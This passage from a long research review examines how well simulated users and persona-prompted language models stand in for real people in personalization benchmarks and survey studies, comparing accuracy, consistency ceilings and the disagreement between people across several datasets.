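| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 | unknown |
| Accuracy: pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy: separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
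| Accuracy: personalized model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Gain of personalized over pooled model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The P-SOUPS figures follow almost entirely from its design. Its six users form three pairs with opposite preferences, such as one user who wants short answers and one who wants long ones. If the users in each pair always disagree, every vote is a 3–3 tie and no user is in the minority. A pooled model scores 49%, no better than guessing, because it has no majority preference to learn.

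In PersonalLLM, the eight users disagree on 87% of pairs, but usually only one or two of them dissent. Only 16% of pairs divide the users more evenly. By this stricter measure, the human annotators of TL;DR disagree more than PersonalLLM's users do, yet personalization gains much less on TL;DR. The gain depends on whether the same user dissents predictably, which a count of disagreements does not measure.

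Human disagreement may be largely noise. Suppose five annotators with identical tastes label every pair of summaries. On half of the pairs, one summary is clearly better and all five choose it. On the other half, the summaries are equally good and each annotator picks at random. The annotators would then disagree on 47% of pairs, with at least two dissenters on 31%, and each would agree with the majority 84% of the time. The actual figures for TL;DR are 49%, 27% and 81–87%. TL;DR could therefore show about this much disagreement even if its annotators had no individual preferences for a personalized model to learn. The personalized model's four-point gain suggests that their tastes do differ in some lasting ways, but probably only slightly.

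The audit leaves TL;DR's consistency unknown because the data contain no repeated labels. The synthetic sets have a consistency of 1 by construction. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9.

### Room for personalization

The room for personalization is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the rate at which users repeat their own choices, so users' consistency affects how good a given result looks. If a pooled model predicts 70% of people's choices and people repeat 85% of them, the gap is 15 points, and a personalized method that reaches 76% has closed 40% of it. With perfectly consistent simulated users, the gap would be 30 points, and a method would have to reach 82% to close the same share.

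Perfectly consistent simulated users are also easier to learn from than people. If people are equally sure about every pair, those who repeat 85% of their choices pick the option they prefer about 92% of the time, so about one recorded choice in twelve is a mistake that could mislead a method. In the audit, Group Preference Optimization, a method that learns across many users how to generalize from a few examples, reached 83% accuracy on new PersonalLLM users after 30 comparisons each, compared with 85% for models trained on those users' full data. With people, two or three of those 30 comparisons might have been mistakes.

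Dong and colleagues report that gains from personalization correlate strongly with the room for it, which is the gap between the pooled model's score and the annotators' consistency. The order of the three datasets supports them, but this definition of room has a weakness. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model scores 74% and the simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the room is 26 points. On TL;DR, the pooled model scores 64%, so the room would also be 26 points if annotators were 90% consistent. Yet personalization gained 14 points on PersonalLLM and only 4 on TL;DR.

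A pooled model cannot predict individual tastes, and it may also be bad at predicting what everyone likes. A better pooled model would fix the second problem without any personalization. The majority vote roughly shows how well a perfect pooled model would do. On TL;DR, it matches individual annotators 81–87% of the time, which leaves at most 3 to 9 points for personalization to gain if annotators are 90% consistent. On P-SOUPS, the same calculation leaves 41 to 49 points. This measure of the room for personalization fits the observed gains much better.

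Which simple method performs better also depends on the dataset. Training a separate reward model for each user beats the pooled model by 31 points on P-SOUPS and 12 on PersonalLLM, which are both synthetic, but loses to it by 2 points on TL;DR, which uses human data. When users mostly agree, discarding everyone else's data does more harm than good. A developer who tested only on the synthetic datasets would miss this loss and conclude that separate models are a strong choice.

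The side effects of personalization vary in the same way. Dong and colleagues started from a reward model that scored 92% on safety questions in a standard test. Its average score fell to 82% after training for individual P-SOUPS users, but was 93% after training for individual TL;DR annotators. A benchmark with extreme users may therefore exaggerate the risks of personalization as well as its benefits.

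TL;DR is a weak guide to how much personalization would help users of a chat assistant. Five annotators are too few to represent any population, and summarizing Reddit posts is a narrow task. People might agree about summaries but differ widely over how much detail or humour they want in advice. The datasets in the audit also differ in task, size and number of users, as well as in whether the users are human. The audit shows that a benchmark's design can produce a large gain, but not how large the gain would be for real people on the tasks in P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM.

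The audit's only minority user, user 8 in PersonalLLM, is also artificial. It is a reward model that agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted 35% of its choices, which is worse than chance, because it learned the majority's preferences, and these are usually the opposite of user 8's. A separate model for user 8 raised that to 71%. The personalized model, which had the best average across users, reached only 57%. Group Preference Optimization did best for user 8, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two other users.

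These results are a good reason to report accuracy for each user, since an average can hide a user whom the method serves badly. They do not show which method would best serve an actual minority, because that depends on how many people hold unusual preferences, how unusual those preferences are, and whether those people resemble one another.

### Whom persona studies claim to represent

The problem of unclear populations extends well beyond these benchmarks. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers that used synthetic personas with language models, published at leading conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. PERSONA was one of them. Personalization was the most common purpose, at 44%.

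Of the 63 studies, 43% targeted the general population, 8% an occupation, and 5% a group such as diabetes patients. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. If a paper doesn't specify whom its personas represent, nobody can confirm or refute its result by testing the corresponding people.

Batzner and colleagues also found that 60% of the studies used fully constructed interactions that were unlikely to resemble real use. In a typical example, the prompt tells the model that a person is politically liberal and opposes military expansion, which few users would announce to an assistant. A third of the studies reused existing persona datasets without changes, so a flaw in one popular dataset can affect many papers.

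The review searched titles and abstracts for the word "persona", which would miss studies that use the term "simulated users" instead, and it excluded preprints and workshop papers. Whether a paper discusses representativeness is also a weak test, since a paper can discuss it and still have unrepresentative personas.

### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks have made simulated users more detailed, but most of those users still have fixed preferences written by a language model. Several benchmarks also choose their test questions so that an unpersonalized answer will fail. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, which contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Without a reminder, most of the tested models followed fewer than 10% of preferences after ten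 turns of unrelated conversation.

This is a sensible test of whether an assistant remembers and follows stated preferences. A grader can tell that a list of jazz clubs ignores the request without an accurate simulation of the person. But the score does not measure how much users lose from unpersonalized answers, because PrefEval includes only questions where such answers go wrong. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar choice by pairing responses of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet one user's needs. This isolates personalization well, but it also removes most of what a pooled model could use to choose between the responses.

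In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent models from guessing preferences by common sense. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic profiles and 1,300 preferences, and they instructed the generating model to produce unique preferences instead of predictable ones such as disliking fast food. Even so, models scored suspiciously well on its multiple-choice questions. When a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the preference.

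*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, makes users' tastes more predictable from their demographics. The researchers took the demographics of its 1,500 profiles from real PRISM participants, then had a language model generate matching tastes, such as music preferences meant to suit a user's age and cultural background. They checked whether the profiles were plausible, which is a poor test for minority users, since a person with unusual tastes for their age can look like an error. An automatic checker flagged 11 profiles as possible contradictions, but the researchers read them and kept them all.

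*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different simplification, that users always want the same thing. It contains 252 personas and 756 interaction histories in which preferences depend on the situation. A researcher might want classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. In a third of the histories, the user also reverses an earlier preference. These changes are scripted, however. At any moment the simulated user has one correct preference, and it keeps giving feedback until a response scores 10 out of 10 for matching that preference. The preferences therefore change without the random inconsistency that lowers the highest score a method can reach with real people.

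Its human checks were also about data quality. Annotators checked whether the dialogues expressed the intended preferences and rated the realism of the users' requests at 4.08 out of 5 on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not represent real behaviour. They chose it partly because it let them guarantee that a model could infer every preference, which they could not do with real conversations.

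Two benchmarks address other weaknesses. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes 250 personas, 50 in each of five languages, and divides the work among three language-model roles so that none sees the answer to a judgement it has to make. This prevents leaks between the roles, but a plan still lists which preferences the user should reveal in each session. *PERMA* (2026) warns that synthetic conversations follow templates that inflate scores, especially when the same model writes the conversations and takes the test. It rewrites the simulated users' messages in the style of real chats while keeping their intent, which makes the messages harder to interpret, but the preferences behind them remain synthetic. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that real chats are harder for models, which extract users' attributes from them less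 accurately than from synthetic ones.

A benchmark may also omit things that users care about because its designers did not think of them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* scored its personalized research tool on more than ten aspects of personalization before testing it with real users, who were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. The paper identifies nine common problems behind the remaining complaints, including suggested actions that were too restrictive and reports that lacked detail. The earlier scores had not detected any of the nine.

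## Survey panels that compare simulated and real individuals

Surveys allow a more direct check than these benchmarks, because real people have answered the same questions as their simulated counterparts. The best-known result, from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), is favourable. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to politics. A language model was then given each transcript and told to answer as that person. The agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats the 15-point difference as the best available estimate of what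 an interview adds to a demographic stereotype.

### What 85% means

The 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by the ceiling set by people's own consistency. A simulator with no information about anyone also scores high on this scale. The 2024 agents ran on GPT-4o. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, and the revised paper gives the raw figures for 150 questions. The last column of the table shows each figure divided by people's own consistency.

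| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

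Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so only scores above 75% show knowledge of individuals. The interview agents cover half of the range from 75% to 100%, agents with both interviews and survey answers cover two thirds, and agents with only demographics cover about 5%. Agents given a short paragraph in which participants described themselves matched 59.7% of answers, barely more than the most common answer did. These paragraphs resemble the personas in most personalization benchmarks much more than a two-hour interview does.

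The paper's personality results show that another common measure can overstate a simulator's accuracy. For each participant, the team correlated the five predicted personality scores with the five real ones. Demographic agents averaged 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. A correlation across traits is high whenever the predictions reflect which traits people in general score high on. When the team instead correlated scores across people, one trait at a time, even the interview agents reached only 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retook the test themselves.

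Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the company.

### Subtracting the item mean

Ahn and colleagues ask how much of the accuracy in studies like this comes from predicting the mean response to each item. They applied one method to four public datasets in which other researchers had already simulated real respondents, but did not reanalyse Park's agents.

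The central dataset is Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Researchers created a "digital twin" of each person, a language model with that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The second dataset, known as the megastudy, comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Members of the same panel were invited to take part in 19 new studies, and the twins answered the same questions. The third combines the 2016 ANES, an American election survey, with predictions from GPT-3. The fourth is SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. A model trained on 170 of them predicted answers in the other 40.

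The method starts by putting all answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *z* be person *p*'s answer to item *i*, *ẑ* the model's prediction, and *z̄* the average human answer to that item. The item mean is then subtracted from both:

$$d_{pi}=z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\qquad \hat d_{pi}=\hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i$$

If people average 60 on a question, and someone who answered 80 has a twin that predicts 65, the real deviation from the average is +20 and the predicted one is +5. The squared correlation between real and predicted deviations, over all people and questions, is the share of individual differences that the model explains. A model that always predicts the average for each question has predicted deviations of zero, so it explains none of these differences, even if its predictions are close to the original answers.

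Ahn and colleagues also compared each model's ordinary accuracy with that of an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers. The accuracy measures differ between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row of this table.

| Dataset | Deviation variance explained by the model | Accuracy: model | Accuracy: item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
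| Megastudy | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline performs better in all four, although it uses no information about the person. The models' predictions do contain some information about individuals. Across 10,000 random reassignments of the megastudy predictions to other participants, the explained share never exceeded 0.04%, compared with 4.4% for the original pairing. But the amount of information is small. If deviations follow a normal distribution, a model that explains 5.3% of their variance correctly predicts whether someone is above or below average about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

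A model with some information about individuals can still be less accurate than a rule with none, because the model also has to estimate the item mean. In the megastudy, the twins' average answer to a question was typically 8.6 points away from the human average, and their information about individuals did not make up for that error.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A researcher who has not yet surveyed anyone has no item means, so twins might be the best source available. In personalization research, however, a pooled model already supplies the average preferences. Simulated users therefore have to reproduce how individuals deviate from that average, which the twins mostly fail to do.

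### One set of twins, two verdicts

Toubia and colleagues, who built the Twin-2K-500 dataset, found that its digital twins predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers. But Peng and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, found that the twins' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with people's answers.

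The teams used different scores. In the megastudy, accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the human's, as a fraction of the scale's length. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 scores 0.83. Guesses near the middle of people's answers are rarely far off, so almost any sensible prediction gets a high accuracy score. The correlation is calculated across people, one question at a time, and rises only if the twins of people who gave high answers also give high answers. Peng and colleagues report both scores for personas with different amounts of information.

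| What the persona contained | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Going by accuracy, 500 answers add almost nothing to 14 demographic facts. Going by correlation, they add about a third, though the result is still low. (The correlation for empty personas is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

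An example from the paper shows how two kinds of twins can tie on one score but not the other. Two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so accuracy is identical, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

Ahn and colleagues settled the disagreement by adding the missing baseline, the item mean, which uses no information about the individual. In their reconstruction of the first team's test, the twins reach 89.0% of people's own consistency and the item mean reaches 92.6%. The favourable verdict therefore rested on a score that this baseline could beat.

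The correlation is the more relevant score for personalization. A personalized method has to learn that one user likes detail more than another does, and it can often do so even if both simulated users' ratings are a point too high. But the twins are not especially reliable for averages either. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying roughly ten people.

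### How much of the difference anyone could predict

A low share of explained variance would be excusable if people's deviations were mostly noise. Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to check, because its fourth wave repeated 88 earlier questions. Person *p*'s deviation on item *i* at time *t* has three parts:

$$d_{pit}=\theta_p+\gamma_{pi}+\varepsilon_{pit}$$

The first part, θ, is the person's general tendency to answer high or low. The second, γ, is their lasting reaction to this particular question, and ε is noise. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the answers resemble each other only through θ and γ. The correlation between the two sets of deviations is therefore the stable share of the variance:

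$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_\gamma}{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_\gamma+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 on the 49 questions with ordered scales, which gives the 61.2% stable share mentioned earlier. The twins explained 5.3% of the variance, or about 9% of the most that any predictor could explain. A better simulator could have predicted most of the variance they missed.

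The estimate depends on people answering afresh each time, because those who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more stable than they are. Park and colleagues suspect that this happened to some extent in their own data, where answers given two weeks apart agreed more closely than the survey's established reliability would predict. The interval in Twin-2K-500 was about twice as long, which should reduce the problem. Even if the true stable share were 45%, the twins would have explained only about an eighth of it.

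Nearly all the stable variance is specific to particular questions. Question-specific reactions account for 54.8% of the total variance, and the general tendency to answer high or low accounts for 6.4%. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. This is a problem for personalization, which depends on particular tastes.

A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, and would have recovered more without noise in that answer, so this part is not inherently hard to predict. The twins did not have access to these earlier answers. The 58% is a useful reference for how well direct evidence of a taste predicts it, but not a fair target for a model that has to infer the taste from other information.

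### Richer personas and newer models

Giving the model more information about each person helped, but only slightly. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics, 2.5% with a condensed psychological profile, and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. The full record explained about two percentage points more than demographics, but participants spent nearly two and a half hours answering the questions.

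Part of the problem is that the model does not fully use the records it is given. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records, and it explained 9.0% of the variance in the megastudy, twice as much as the model. The comparison isn't equal, because the regression could learn from other participants' answers to each question, which the model never saw. But it does show that the records contained more information about individuals than the twins' answers reflected. Even the regression left most of the stable variance unexplained, which suggests a limit to what can be predicted from these records.

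GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did little or no better than GPT-4.1 on the megastudy. They explained between 2.2% and 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4.1 at the same default temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not improve on its best result. These models are no longer the most capable, but results from the interview agents also suggest that capability matters less than one might expect. The agents reached 85% of people's own consistency with GPT-4o and about 87% with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, on a slightly different set of questions.

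Longer interviews also bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the whole interview reached 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the facts people reported rather than from how they expressed them.

### What fine-tuning changes

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on human answers. Persona-prompted models tend to give answers that are too similar to one another, and fine-tuning can correct this without making any individual prediction more accurate. In the megastudy, the spread of the twins' answers to a typical question was 63% of the human spread. The spread rose to 93% after Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers.

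The same fine-tuning made the twins' answers less useful for distinguishing individuals. The question-specific variance they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Their average answers also moved further from the human averages, with the typical error rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points. In a separate fine-tuned model for Twin-2K-500, the recovered question-specific variance fell more steeply, from 5.7 to 0.5 points. The fine-tuned simulators' answers varied more, but most of the added variation did not match the variation between the people they represented, so selecting a simulator only by the spread of its answers would have favored the worse one.

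Fine-tuning can work when the training data include the questions the model will be tested on. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, on the interviews, survey records and target answers of some participants, then tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of the prompted Claude agents. Training with demographics in place of the interviews and survey records gave only 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed information about each person.

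Decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 72.6% accuracy when predicting each answer from a participant's demographics and other survey answers, almost the same as the Claude agents with interviews and survey records. When trained on target answers from only 200 people, the trees scored 69.8%, slightly more than the interview agents.

The benefit of fine-tuning largely disappears on new questions. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% on studies it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, explained 1.8% on the unseen studies. Testing a personalized assistant is closer to the unseen case, because the assistant keeps writing new responses and the simulated user has to judge texts that nobody has rated before.

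### Questions that personas answer well

The averages combine very different results across questions. In Twin-2K-500, ten questions asked whether participants supported particular policies. Lasting question-specific reactions made up 56% of the variance on these questions, and the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of this, about a quarter. On 29 questions outside the policy task, such reactions made up 50% of the variance, but the twins recovered only 0.4 points. Another ten questions asked participants to estimate how many other people supported each policy, and the twins recovered 1.5 points on these.

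The ANES results have a similar pattern. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but only 5% in their interest in politics and almost none in their patriotism. Politics is a favourable subject for a persona because opinions on different issues tend to go together, so someone's party and ideology are good predictors of their view of a tax or a border policy. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show whether the personas lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

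A close match between persona and question probably also explains much of the interview agents' success. They were ten points more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, while the twins were less accurate than the item mean. The interviews covered participants' families, work, religion and politics, as does the General Social Survey. The team removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student has not said whether they have a supervisor at work, but the model can make a good guess.

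The agents' failures are the best evidence for this explanation. The same participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. With the same model and transcripts, the agents predicted these choices no more accurately than a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone. Within each game, the correlation between agents' and people's choices averaged 0.11, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. Adding the survey records did not improve the agents' predictions.

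The two studies therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of the same model without a persona than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with demographic agents, which agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. The pattern reversed for agents with interviews and survey records, which agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. A simulation can therefore match a person more closely than it matches a generic simulation when it has extensive information about that person and the questions are closely related to that information.

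In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the Dutch LISS panel, which has surveyed the same households for years. They built personas from what respondents had said before 2023 and predicted what the same people said afterwards, with 500 respondents for each of two tasks. Some personas contained only 34 background variables, others added a written profile, and the most detailed also retrieved past answers related to the question.

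On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the respondent, 50.7% with background variables and 53.1% with retrieved answers. The best of the twelve combinations of model and persona reached 53.6%. Population-level results improved much more, with the distance between GPT-5.4's answer distributions and the human ones falling from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 means identical. The 0.53 baseline was easy to improve on because a model that answers the same question 500 times with no persona gives much the same answer each time.

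Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by how similar their answers were, did the same for the simulated ones, and compared the groupings. A score of 1 would mean the groupings were identical, and a score near 0 would mean they overlapped no more than expected by chance. Eleven of the twelve combinations scored 0.011 or less, and the other scored 0.133. Anyone who uses simulated people to discover what types of user exist may therefore find types that don't correspond to those among real people.

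The personas matched the human distributions best on family, politics and religion, and worst on social life, leisure and personality. They were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike, which are easy for any predictor. They did worst with respondents who had rare patterns of answers. Accuracy barely differed by gender, age or household type, so a fairness check across demographic groups would have missed the people the personas represented worst.

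### From survey answers to preferences between responses

None of these panels asked people to choose between two chatbot responses, and there are reasons to expect different results for that task. A survey question such as whether to raise taxes is the same for everyone and has a clear subject, whereas two responses differ in many ways at once, including length, tone, accuracy and examples, and which difference matters depends on the reader. A persona may be enough to predict how someone votes but not whether they prefer a table or a paragraph.

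The megastudy by Peng and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Correlations between people and their twins were relatively high for questions about interactions with technology. They were lower for positive or negative evaluations, and when different participants saw different versions of a question. Judging a chatbot's response is an evaluation, and in ordinary use each person sees different responses. The two lower correlations therefore suggest that chatbot preferences will be harder to simulate than answers to the average survey question, although both effects come from an exploratory analysis of 19 studies.

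Twins also tended to answer questions with correct answers perfectly, while their human counterparts did not. In a survey this distorts a few items, but it could matter more when a simulated user rates an assistant. The simulated user may mark down a confident answer that the real person would like, because it detects an error the person would miss. Twins were also more favourable to technology than people were, for instance in accepting hiring decisions by algorithms.

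The room for personalization is equally uncertain. The 61.2% stable share comes from questions about attitudes, judgement and economic choices. Preferences between responses could be less stable, because people may care little about the difference between two good answers, or more stable, because someone who dislikes long replies encounters them every day. Finding out requires repeated choices by the same people between the same responses, which surveys don't provide.

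As with survey answers, direct evidence about a particular taste is probably far more useful for predicting chat preferences than a general description of the person. The nearest equivalent of an earlier survey answer is a user's past choices between similar responses. These are less informative than an answer to the identical question, so 58% is probably optimistic for them. But they concern the taste in question, which demographics and personality scores mostly do not.

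## Studies of disagreement between people and of minority views

If simulated users agree with each other more than real users do, a test may understate the benefit of personalization. If they disagree in ways that real users don't, the test rewards methods for adapting to those differences. Persona-prompted models are prone to both problems.

### How much simulated users disagree

Zollo and colleagues compared PersonalLLM's simulated users with a persona-prompted panel. The 1,000 PersonalLLM users were random mixtures of ten reward models. For the panel, a single reward model scored the benchmark's eight responses to each prompt 500 times, each time with a different persona from the PersonaHub collection. The most popular response won a majority of the panel's votes on nearly 90% of prompts, but a majority of the mixtures' votes on only about half. At least five of the eight responses were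 some user's favourite on about 30% of prompts with personas, compared with 60% with mixtures.

The comparison can't show which population is more realistic, because neither is human and users who chose at random would disagree more than either. The design also favours the mixtures, since the ten reward models already score responses differently and a panel of 1,000 is more likely than a panel of 500 to include an unusual favourite. The comparison does show that this reward model often scores the same response highest under most personas.

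Comparisons with people also find too little disagreement among simulated respondents. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area by giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. They registered predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorized the results. With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the average variance per question was 0.06 for the simulated answers and 0.10 for those of the 1,161 residents who later took the survey.

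The simulation was also poor at predicting which questions would divide people most. Its ranking of the questions by variance correlated at 0.31 with the human ranking, while the rankings from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.92. Fine-tuning the model on an earlier year's survey raised the first correlation to 0.44.

How much spread a simulation loses depends on the question. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers said what instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. They measured how far simulated answers would have to shift, on average, to match the human distribution. For the number of packets bought, several models came reasonably close to the human averages, but the best of the ten was still 1.47 away from the human distribution. A baseline that pooled all the human answers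 and predicted the same distribution for every promotion was 0.64 away. The best models easily beat the same kind of baseline, however, at predicting how buyers would divide among three brands.

### Whether the right groups disagree

A simulation can have the right amount of disagreement and still put it between the wrong people. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested this on three tasks. One was OpinionQA's poll questions. Another was the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the last was rating the appeal of website designs. The team divided the human participants into subgroups by up to four attributes, such as age, education and religion. For subgroups *g* and *h*, they calculated

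$$D(g,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} d\big(P_g(s),P_h(s)\big)$$

where *P* is a subgroup's distribution of answers to item *s* and *d* is the distance between two distributions. They calculated the same quantity for models prompted to act as members of each subgroup, then correlated the human and simulated distances across pairs of subgroups. A strong positive correlation would mean that the subgroups furthest apart in reality were also furthest apart in the simulation.

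Of the 16 combinations of model and task, 11 had a negative correlation. Correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on website designs, to 0.30, for a small Qwen model on OpinionQA. No model did well on every task it was tested on.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because the team tested only pairs of subgroups that disagreed strongly. The human distances for these pairs are all large, which leaves little variation for a simulator to track. If simulated and human distances were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 across all pairs, the correlation among the 5% of pairs that disagree most would be only about 0.34. Some pairs may also rank among the most extreme by chance, since a subgroup defined by four attributes can contain few people. A correlation of 0.30 is therefore compatible with a fairly good simulator. The many negative results are harder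 to explain this way, but they do not show that the models would fail to distinguish strongly opposed groups from similar ones.

Bafna and colleagues obtained better results by fixing the two groups and asking which questions would divide them. Simulated and human differences correlated at 0.88 for city and county residents and 0.68 for Black and White residents. The correlation was only 0.08 for conservatives and liberals, but these groups barely differed on the survey's mostly local questions, and even the differences in two halves of the human sample correlated at just 0.35. The better results may be partly due to the personas, which contained hundreds of earlier answers to the same local survey, while those in the subgroup study contained at most four attributes.

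Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographics of real respondents to an American survey and a 63-country survey. They compared how much of the variance each demographic attribute explained in the real and simulated answers. In an extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. Across the American questions, the simulated figure exceeded the real one by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt.

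The gaps between simulated groups were two to four times as large as the real ones, which could mislead a developer who wants to adapt a product to different groups. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the simulations to find the group that held an attitude most strongly, they got the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

The same models reproduced the overall distribution of answers well when asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. On the American survey, their distributions scored between 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Yet none predicted individuals' answers better than a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

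### Why personas miss the disagreement

The simplest explanation is that the facts in a typical persona predict little about what a person will say. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Facts about the judges, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits, explained less than 10% of the variance in nine datasets and 10.6% in the tenth. Similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

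Those percentages include variance unrelated to disagreement, because everyone finds some texts more toxic than others. Once that variance is removed, the published figures imply that persona facts explain about 1% to 15% of the differences between people judging the same text. The upper end is close to the 15% that a regression on much richer records explained in Ahn and colleagues' survey panel. Choosing between two chatbot responses is probably more like judging a text than like voting.

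Hu and Collier also tested whether models could use the available predictive information. On questions from an election survey, one of the best models of the time captured 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often captured almost none. In the text datasets, a persona could move a prediction by a point, but rarely from one end of the scale to the other. Personas helped most where judges disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and less when ratings ranged from 0 to 4.

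Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied when personas help. They took the questions with the most and the least varied human answers from four German and American surveys, then built personas from five attributes chosen for each question. Across six models, persona-prompted answers matched the human distribution better on the divisive questions than on those where people mostly agreed. Without personas, the reverse was true.

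This result is encouraging only for distributional fidelity. A model without a persona tends to repeat one answer, which suits questions people agree on. Varied personas spread the answers out, which can improve the match on divisive questions even if the wrong simulated people give the unusual answers. The study compared only population totals, so it could not detect such errors.

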